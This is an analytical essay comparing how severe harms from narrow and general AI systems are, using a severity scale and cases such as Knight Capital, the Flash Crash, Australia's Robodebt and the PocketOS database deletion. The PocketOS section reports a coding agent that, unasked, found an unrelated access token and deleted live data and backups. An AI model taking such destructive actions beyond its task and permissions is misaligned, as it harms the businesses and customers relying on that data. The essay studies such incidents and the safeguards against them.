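# Are Harms from General AI Systems More Severe than Harms from Narrow Ones?

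## Narrow systems, general systems and how severity is measured

Narrow AI systems do one job, such as trading shares, scoring job applicants or flagging suspicious payments. General systems, which spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, run on large language models and will attempt nearly any task that a user can put into words. Both have done harm, but a common claim is that general systems do worse harm because they act faster than narrow ones and reach more people, organisations and kinds of work.

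*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) predicts "more, and more severe" incidents as AI systems become more capable, act more independently and are more widely adopted. A rising count of incidents supports the prediction about frequency, not the one about severity. The paper's examples, which include a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code, show that general systems can do serious damage, but not that narrow systems do less. Comparing the two requires a workable definition of each kind of system and a way to measure severity.

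### Where the line runs

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of system by how they are trained. Developers of a task-specific system start from a task and express it as examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a past loan application and whether the borrower repaid. They train the system to reproduce those answers and hope it will do as well on new applications. Developers of a general-purpose language model start from ordinary text. They hide some of the words and train the model to fill them in, a method called self-supervision because the text supplies both the question and the answer. In learning to do this for almost any sentence, the model forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks it was not trained to do.

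The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model more by what it can do than by how it is trained. The model must show "significant generality", be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" however its maker brings it to market, and be suitable for use in many other products. The definition includes models trained on large amounts of data through self-supervision, but it does not require this kind of training.

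A narrow system is a program or model built for one task. The term is slightly broader than Wang and colleagues' "task-specific" because it also covers programs that follow hand-written rules and involve no training, such as some trading programs and formulas for calculating welfare debts. A general system is one that runs on a general-purpose model. An agent is a general system that acts through tools over many steps, for instance by running code, using websites or sending messages.

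The border between narrow and general systems is blurred. A company can adapt a general model to a single task, such as ranking CVs, by training it a little more on examples of that task (fine-tuning). Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose, because fine-tuning modifies a working model and keeps its internal representation, whereas a new narrow task usually requires a new model. By that rule, one CV screener can count as general and another as narrow even if they look identical to an applicant. The screener that runs on a language model does the same task as the other, but it may share that model and its errors with hundreds of unrelated products.

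A general agent can also operate a narrow tool, such as a trading program or software that predicts protein structures, and any resulting harm then involves both systems. Neither the border between narrow and general systems nor the terminology is settled. Wang and colleagues list "predictive" and "discriminative" as rival names for the narrow side and "foundation" and "generative" for the general side, and they concede that some models fit neither description well. BERT, for example, is a language model trained by self-supervision, but it does not write fluent new text.

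Their distinction is most useful to the study of harm for what it implies about testing. The makers of a narrow system can hold back some examples with known outcomes and measure how often the system gets them right. A general system has no single task to test, so evaluators rely on benchmarks, which are often very different from what people do with the model. If someone tests a narrow system before release, its faults should therefore be easier to find than those of a general system.

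### A scale for severity

Severity is how bad a harm is once it happens. It is distinct from probability, but the word "risk" makes the two easy to confuse. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses "harm" for losses that have already occurred and "risk" for losses that might occur, with risk covering both their likelihood and their potential severity. A system can be dangerous because it often does a little damage or because it could, on rare occasions, do a lot.

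The most detailed scale in current use has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. It goes back to a taxonomy of AI harm from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, to which Simon Mylius added measurable criteria. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the five levels to reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that volunteers and experts submit; MIT's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of classified incidents at 1,600. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the same scale for a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five levels for each risk, so that "probably minor, with a small chance of catastrophe" was a possible answer.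 The study's thresholds for physical harm and financial loss were these:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
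| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

The right-hand column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the floor for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but found in a pilot that some risks already cost more than that every year. They raised the floor to $100 billion and left the ceiling of level 4 at $10 billion. Up to that ceiling, each threshold is a hundred times the previous one, so the scale is good at distinguishing a small firm's bad week from a national disaster but poor at distinguishing two disasters of roughly the same size.

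The levels are also hard to compare across types of harm. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) cautions that a level 4 loss of money, for example, should not be taken as equivalent to a level 4 loss of life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their top level, which includes both permanent authoritarian rule and a million deaths, although permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths.

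Severity ratings can be wrong even within one type of harm. A language model rates the tracker's incidents by reading the reports, and Mylius estimated from spot checks that about a fifth of incidents had a score one or two points away from a human's. For financial harm, one point can mean a hundredfold difference. MIT now describes the classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts, which is reassuring about the classifier but also means that experts disagree with each other. Vei and colleagues conclude from disagreements of this kind that researchers should rely only on the order of the levels, not the distances between them. On that view, a gap of one level between a narrow and a general system is weak evidence, but a gap of two or three is worth taking seriously.

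Psychological and dignitary harms fit the scale worst. The Delphi study's ten categories included none for distress, delusion or humiliation. A faked sexual image of a named woman may cause no financial loss or physical injury, and the closest categories, malicious content and civil rights, are scored mainly by the number of people affected, often in thousands, so even ruinous harm to one person barely raises the score. MIT has since added three categories to its tracker (psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse), which partly addresses the problem.

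Severity scales make no adjustment for who suffers the harm, as Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a proposal for deciding when an AI failure needs a response from several countries. For example, the same chatbot reply can be harmless to most readers but dangerous to someone with psychosis.

A last difficulty is deciding what counts as one harm. Suppose that a faulty system overcharges ten thousand people by $1,000 each. Each loss is negligible on its own, but together they come to $10 million, which is level 3. The tracker rates one incident at a time, and MIT warns that it therefore misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of labour. Gomez and colleagues would instead pool incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set period, and rate the cluster. Pooling by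 cause is fairer for comparing narrow and general systems, because it treats a slow error that runs for years the same way as a fast one that makes the news. It would be unfair to compare the worst single event from one kind of system with the running total from the other.

Total harm can also mislead, because it grows with exposure, meaning how much people use a system. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can cause more total harm than a rarely used program and still be safer per use. Harm per use is total harm divided by exposure. A hospital choosing between two products wants this figure, while a regulator deciding where to send inspectors may want the total.

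### Five factors and a simple formula

How large a harm grows depends on several things besides the kind of system that caused it. Five of them are possible to trace in most documented cases:

- Speed is the number of consequential actions a system takes in a given time, compared with how fast people can notice and intervene.
- Breadth is the number of people, organisations and kinds of task that one system, or one underlying model, reaches.
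- Time to detection runs from the first harmful action until someone able to act knows about it. Victims may have known for months.
- Human response shows up as time to stop, which runs from detection until the harmful actions cease.
- Reversibility is the share of the harm that people can undo afterwards, and what undoing it costs.

Multiplication gives a rough idea of how they combine:

*harm = harmful actions per hour × places in use × loss per action × (time to detection + time to stop)*

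*lasting harm = harm × the share that nobody can undo*

A hypothetical example shows why we can learn little about severity from speed alone. Suppose two systems each run in one place, and each harmful action costs someone $100. System A takes 10,000 harmful actions an hour, and its operators shut it down after 45 minutes. It does $750,000 of harm, a "minor" loss on the five-level scale. System B takes only 10 harmful actions an hour but runs for two years, or 17,520 hours, before anyone stops it. It does about $17.5 million of harm, which is 23 times as much as A and one level higher on the scale.

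Now suppose that 10% of A's harm is permanent, because most of its victims get their money back within days, and that 50% of B's harm is permanent, because after two years some of its victims have moved, gone bankrupt or died. The lasting harm is $75,000 for A and nearly $8.8 million for B. The ratio of B's harm to A's rises from 23 to about 117.

Other numbers would reverse the result. If someone had caught System B after a month, it would have done about $730,000 of harm, slightly less than A. If A had run in 24 places at once for the same 45 minutes, it would have done more harm than B. A system doesn't have to be general to spread harm that widely. Gomez and colleagues cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, in which ordinary security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. When many users suffer the same error because they depend on the same or similar systems,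 the failure is correlated, and firms lose the usual chance to take warning from one another's mistakes.

The formula has no term for whether a system is narrow or general, so generality can make harm worse only by changing one or more of its quantities. The common claim concerns two of them, speed and breadth. It leaves out how long the harm runs, how much of it lasts, and the loss per action, which depends heavily on what people have connected the system to.

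Straight multiplication fails in at least three situations. One is a cascade, in which one failure sets off others. Gomez and colleagues describe the Flash Crash of 2010, when a single large sell order interacted with trading algorithms that followed similar strategies, and nearly $1 trillion of market value briefly vanished within fifteen minutes. Counting the seller's own trades would not have produced that figure. They also cite work by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image could compromise up to a million AI agents as each passed the attack to its neighbours. In such cases, the outcome depends on whether the failure spreads faster than people can contain it.

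Thresholds cause a different error. A bank can absorb a long run of small losses and then fail on the next one, so the last $100 lost does far more damage than the first. The reverse happens when a system runs out of targets. Once an agent has deleted an entire database, a delay in noticing adds nothing to the loss unless the backups expire in the meantime. For harms like that, the formula overstates the importance of detection, and how much the agent could reach matters more than how fast it acts.

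The most similar published formula is one that Gomez and colleagues offer as background for regulators: *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ. Here *C* is the baseline cost for each person or organisation affected, *N* is how many there are, *D* is the fraction of the damage that is beyond recovery, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working baseline. Time affects the result only through *N*, so the formula is less useful for comparing fast harms with slow ones. But *C*ᵣ accounts for the money spent on recovery even when it succeeds, which the simpler formula omits. Harm that is fully reversible in principle may still require years of casework.

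### Four layers of reversibility

A single figure for the share of harm that nobody can undo leaves out a lot of detail. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers, each a precondition for the next, and estimate *D* for each layer on a scale from 0 (everything recoverable) to 1 (nothing recoverable).

The first layer is containment, which is whether anyone can halt the process doing the harm. Responders can usually tell within hours. The second is control, which is whether the people responsible can again direct, modify or shut down the system. This may take days or weeks to establish. A system may have stopped doing new damage even though its owner has permanently lost control of it. The third layer is the technical state, such as data, model weights and how the system ran before the incident, which takes weeks to months to assess. Restoring a database from a backup may be quick,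 but a model trained on poisoned data may need complete retraining, which can be too expensive even when it is technically possible. The last layer is the social state, including trust in institutions, the structure of markets and democratic processes, which may take years to assess.

Their worked example is the Pravda network, a Russian operation that, with its predecessors, publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. Developers can partly contain the problem by blocking individual websites, but new sites keep appearing. No single body controls the training of all the affected models, so cleaning them would require coordinated retraining across the industry. The damage to public trust in AI-generated information has no obvious remedy.

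Nobody knows the true value of *D* early in an incident. Gomez and colleagues recommend starting from the worst value consistent with the first reports and revising it later, because a response delayed by an optimistic first guess may no longer be possible. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has value in itself when the damage may be permanent and the facts are uncertain. Starting from the worst value is sensible in an emergency, but it would be misleading in a comparison of past cases. It would inflate *D* for recent cases, whose damage has not been fully counted, and most cases involving general systems are recent.

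The strict order of the layers is also doubtful. In the scheme, permanent loss of control sets *D* to 1 for the technical and social layers too, because both kinds of recovery are supposed to require control first. But a government can refund people a system wrongly charged without repairing the system, and a court can compensate victims of software that no one can trace. The layers describe systems and institutions rather than injured people, so the share of a victim's harm that nobody can undo has to come from the facts of each case, and it is all of the harm when the victim dies.

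## Losses within minutes: Knight Capital's trading program and PocketOS's coding agent

Any extra harm that general systems cause through speed should be easiest to see in accidents that were over within minutes. Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a trading program that could only send orders to stock markets. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In both cases, the company running the system was also its main victim, so the losses are easier to trace than harm spread among strangers.

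### The server that Knight missed

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS took incoming "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders as needed and sent those to markets to be filled. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, later described what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

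The fault was in Power Peg, a function of SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

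In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one server. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

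When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of only about $115 per trade.

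Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error in SMARS described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Almost as soon as trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an open order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and could not block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at the average rate for the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million within a second, so an automatic block at that level might have kept the loss trivial.

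Instead, Knight's technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. The firm had no emergency procedure and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had detected the problem quickly, so nearly all of the 45 minutes passed between detecting it and stopping it.

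The error also gave some other investors worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and gave others better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Part of Knight's loss was presumably other investors' gain, so the market as a whole may have lost well under $460 million.

### Stopping a market without finding the fault

Two years earlier, a futures exchange had shown the value of an automatic brake during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The large sell order behind the crash came from a fund manager, who used a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts (75,000 futures that track the S&P 500 share index). According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, the program aimed for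 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Major indices that were already down more than 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange, the CME, paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings. In slides for a joint meeting later that month, the SEC and CFTC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause.

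The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate a fault, and the exchange did not need to. At the moment of the pause, the fund manager's program still had more than half of its order to sell, and it kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose, so the recovery cannot have come from somebody switching it off. This shows that a market can recover while the program that set off the fall is still selling, though a single event does not prove that the pause caused the recovery.

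The pause covered only one market. Buyers were also disappearing from the markets for individual shares, where more than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, many at a penny or less. After the close, the exchanges cancelled these trades under their rules on "clearly erroneous" transactions. They could do so because share trades then took three business days to settle. Until a trade settled, it was a promise to exchange shares for money, and both sides had accepted in advance that an exchange might void it.

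Cancellation reversed only part of the harm. Someone who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back, because a 50% drop didn't reach the 60% threshold for cancellation. Still, most of the paper loss of nearly $1 trillion disappeared within the hour. The loss at its peak would have counted as catastrophic on the five-level severity scale, but the lasting loss was far smaller.

The SEC soon extended trading pauses to individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that rules the SEC approved in June 2010 required all US exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% in the preceding five. These rules were poorly suited to Knight's error two years later because they respond to sudden price changes, whereas Knight's main problem was the quantity it traded, often at prices close to normal.

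A different SEC rule did address quantity. Since 2011 it had required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the rule. The regulator had foreseen the danger, but its rule could stop trades only if Knight built the limit into its software.

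### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's customers use its software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

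By Crane's account, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it found credentials that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. This required an access token, a kind of password for programs, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also allowed data to be deleted.

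The agent then sent one command to delete the volume through Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the host instructions. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on, along with its backups. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It added that it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. A language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation, which may not match the process that led to the action. The command is better evidence, because it specified a volume to delete and contained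 nothing that would have limited the deletion to staging.

Crane also says that the agent had been given written instructions against destructive actions. The one it quoted back to him forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Such instructions influence what a model does, but they cannot block a command. Railway's system could have blocked the deletion, and it already had a safeguard for people using the company's website. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the website held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case users changed their minds. The API command deleted them at once, because Railway had built the API for automated scripts that expect an instruction to take effect immediately. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes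 the delay as a setting in the deletion code, so it was available but not applied to the API command.

The two companies disagree about whether every Railway token gives full access. Crane wrote that every token does. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Neither disputes that the token the agent found could delete the live database.

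### How much data came back

Published accounts of the damage contradict one another, mainly because they date from different days. When Crane wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and every reservation and new customer account created since that backup was missing. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane had spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

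He reasonably believed the backups were gone, because Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Abdelwahab explains that the company also kept "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer had set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, although the data still existed.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper confirmed the figure, counting from when he connected with Crane. The half-hour must run from a later conversation, because Crane first alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and the recovery took about two days.

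PocketOS probably permanently lost little or none of the deleted data, though it and its customers did lose the weekend. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Crane has confirmed the recovery in less specific words. No outside party has published a check, but the founder and the host agree that the data was recovered. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists "significant data loss", which fits Crane's first post better than the final outcome.

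Railway changed the API within days. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as deletions on the website do, and Abdelwahab says the deletion of backups is delayed too. With that delay, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion as soon as Crane noticed it. A delay helps less with damage that nobody notices, such as an agent filling a database with false records, because the 48 hours may pass before anyone looks.

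### Counting disasters and counting actions

PocketOS is one of many companies whose own agents have damaged their systems. The security vendor Cyera, which has a commercial interest in the subject, published *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). The study started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed a company's live systems without an attacker's involvement. The study classified 137 incidents as real-world damage, and 65 of those were deletions of data or code. Almost all the deletions involved a coding agent that could run destructive commands without a confirmation step.

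Their totals are good only for rough proportions. Their three categories of incidents add up to 218 rather than 188, and a chart gives 69 deletions where the text gives 65. They used a language model to clean and group the reports before checking them by hand, and they acknowledge that dramatic incidents are more likely to be reported publicly. The causes can also be uncertain. They attribute a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to an internal agent, but the OECD's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026) attributes an AWS outage, possibly the same one, to human error.

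Halamish and Tokarev also describe the damage as usually irreversible, but they do not report how many victims recovered their data. They open with PocketOS but do not mention the recovery. Their evidence on prevention is stronger. If nearly all the deletions happened in places without a confirmation step, requiring approval for destructive commands is an obvious first remedy.

A list of disasters does not show how often agents cause them, because it leaves out the times when nothing went wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) helps fill this gap with a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message, from customers who had connected Anthropic's models to their own software. The company estimated that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted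 permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

At 0.8%, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions. If each action carried the same independent chance of being irreversible, an agent taking 100 actions would have a 55% probability of taking at least one that was. Real actions are not independent, and most irreversible ones are probably intended, like Anthropic's example of an email to a customer. Neither Anthropic nor Cyera provides the share of irreversible actions that are also serious mistakes, which is the figure that would matter most for severity.

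Anthropic's estimate has other weaknesses. The company studied its own models and used one of them, Claude, to classify the actions. For privacy reasons, it could not inspect the underlying data by hand. It also could not tell whether some actions were only simulations. Reversibility is also hard to judge from the action itself. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume would now start a 48-hour wait, even with the same wording.

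The same study suggests that a confirmation step may not protect people for long if they can turn it off. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped paying attention. Interrupting works well when a mistake unfolds over several minutes, but it comes too late when a single command deletes the data.

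Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies giving agents more freedom to act unattended. Growing use may also explain some of it, since Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. These counts measure how often agents do harm, not how severe the harm is.

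### What generality added

On the factors that determine how large a harm grows, the two accidents compare as follows:

| | Knight Capital | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 million trades in about 45 minutes | One deletion, in about nine seconds |
| Breadth | 154 stocks and the investors trading them | One company and the rental firms using its software |
| Time to detection | Almost immediate once trading began | Under ten minutes |
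| Time to stop | About 45 minutes | None: the deletion was already complete |
| Reversibility | A final loss of over $460 million | Data recovered after about two days; lost working time was not |

The narrow system was faster, even though Knight's loss took 45 minutes and PocketOS's took nine seconds. At its average rate, SMARS made more than 13,000 trades every nine seconds and cost Knight about $1.5 million in that time. An agent built on a language model is slower than a trading program because it has to generate text before each action. Both systems acted faster than a person could step in. More speed would not have increased PocketOS's loss, because the agent's first destructive command deleted everything in the volume.

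The narrow system also did more financial damage. Knight's loss is level 4, or "severe", on the five-level scale. Nobody has published a total for PocketOS, but a weekend of disruption at a small software company and its customers could hardly have cost the $100 million needed to reach that level. A loss between $10,000 and $1 million, or level 2, seems more likely. If Railway had kept no disaster backups, the damage could have threatened PocketOS's survival and still been far smaller than Knight's loss.

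Most of the gap comes from what each company had connected its system to. A simple script with PocketOS's token and the same command would have deleted the same volume, and an agent with Knight's access to the stock market and no enforced limit could have lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Knight and Railway both had safeguards, but these didn't cover the routes through which the losses occurred. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out. Railway delayed deletions made through its website, which people use, but not those made through its API, which programs use.

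Generality still helps explain how a task in a test environment reached PocketOS's live database. A narrow program for updating credentials would probably have stopped with an error message. The agent could search unrelated files, recognise a token, work out how to use it and write a command that nobody had planned for. SMARS stayed within its task, repeating one permitted kind of action millions of times. Knight could have prevented its accident by checking the eighth server or testing the old code. PocketOS could hardly have tested for the agent's exact sequence of steps, although an audit of its tokens would have shown that a deletion was possible.

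The agent's flexibility made the accident more likely and increased the loss from a single action by extending the damage beyond the test environment. A company can estimate the worst case for a narrow system from the program's job and the limits on that job, but the estimate for an agent has to include everything that can be reached with any password or token the agent might find.

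## Harm over years: Australia's automated welfare debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated debt-collection system, nicknamed Robodebt, that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients without a proper legal basis. It counts as a narrow system, though many people would not call it AI because it followed rules that officials had written and its central calculation was a simple division. It is a good test of how much speed and breadth matter because it was far slower than Knight Capital's trading program and did one job for one government department.

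### How an average became a debt

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. Recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink, the welfare service run by what was then the Department of Human Services. Their employers separately reported their pay to the tax office. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, explains how the system used the two sets of figures:

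1. It compared the pay reported by the employer with the income reported by the recipient.
2. If the two did not match, it sent the recipient a letter asking for an explanation through a website.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, it divided that figure equally among the fortnights of the employment period.
4. It recalculated each fortnight's benefit as though the recipient had earned the average, and treated anything paid above the new amount as a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

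Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, for a total of A$26,000. From January to June she has no work, correctly reports zero income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To simplify the real rates, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

Her employer reports paying her A$26,000 during the financial year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been only A$50 a fortnight, so the system counts A$450 of every payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights the "debt" comes to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her earnings from July to December, but she was not claiming benefits then, so this does not reduce the debt.

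If the employer had given the real dates of her employment, the system would have found no overpayment, but employers could give the whole financial year as the period. The error was also predictable, because averaging works for someone with steady pay, but many people on benefits work irregular hours. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which summarises an expert report for the Royal Commission, adds that students are especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

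Proving the system wrong was hard. It looked back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Recipients who logged in and confirmed their annual pay figure, which was often correct, got no warning that the system would then average it.

### What the government demanded and took

According to the summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia ruling in a class action by welfare recipients, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$1,970 each.

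Other counts are higher. The BBC's *Robodebt* puts the number of people affected at more than half a million. The class action had about 648,000 members, but some of them had debts based on payslips and other records they had supplied, rather than on averaging.

The A$751 million was worth a little over US$500 million, about as much as Knight lost, and is also a level 4 loss on the five-level severity scale. Robodebt reached that level much more slowly. Before it began, staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year. After the full launch in September 2016, the system sent 20,000 letters a week, or one every 30 seconds. This was much faster than the manual reviews, but still slow enough for people to notice a pattern of errors and stop the letters.

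The system also did not need many uses to reach many people. Recipients could not switch to another welfare agency, and the government could deduct the debts from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Every debt calculated by averaging depended on the same false assumption, so the failures were correlated within a single program.

### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, identified the legal problem before the first debt notice went out. More warnings followed:

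| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme in March 2015 from a proposal that does not mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reports demonstrably wrong debts, and the main welfare-sector body writes to the minister | The department pauses the online system for improvements, while ministers defend the scheme |
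| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | The department does not appeal and continues averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice concludes that averaging is not permissible | Nobody has the draft finalised or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors find no legal basis for a debt that a recipient has challenged in court | The department aims to recalculate the debt as zero and end the case, but also seeks further advice |
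| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone cannot establish a debt | The government settles a second court case and in November stops raising debts on averages alone |

Officials knew about the fault before it did any harm, so by the usual measure, time to detection was zero. The scheme still lasted for years because the people who understood the problem often lacked the power to stop it, and some of those with the power never received a clear warning or did not pursue the warnings they had.

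The 2014 warning did not reach Cabinet. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, signed a document that said the law would need to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said that no legislation was necessary and that income would be assessed as before. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had changed. The BBC reports that he rejected the findings against him and said he had acted in good faith on his department's advice.

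The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a chance to stop the scheme in early 2017. Officials gave the Ombudsman's office new legal advice that supported averaging, along with a false explanation of why it contradicted the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman's report that April accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers then cited the report against critics, and it probably prolonged the scheme when it should have helped end it sooner.

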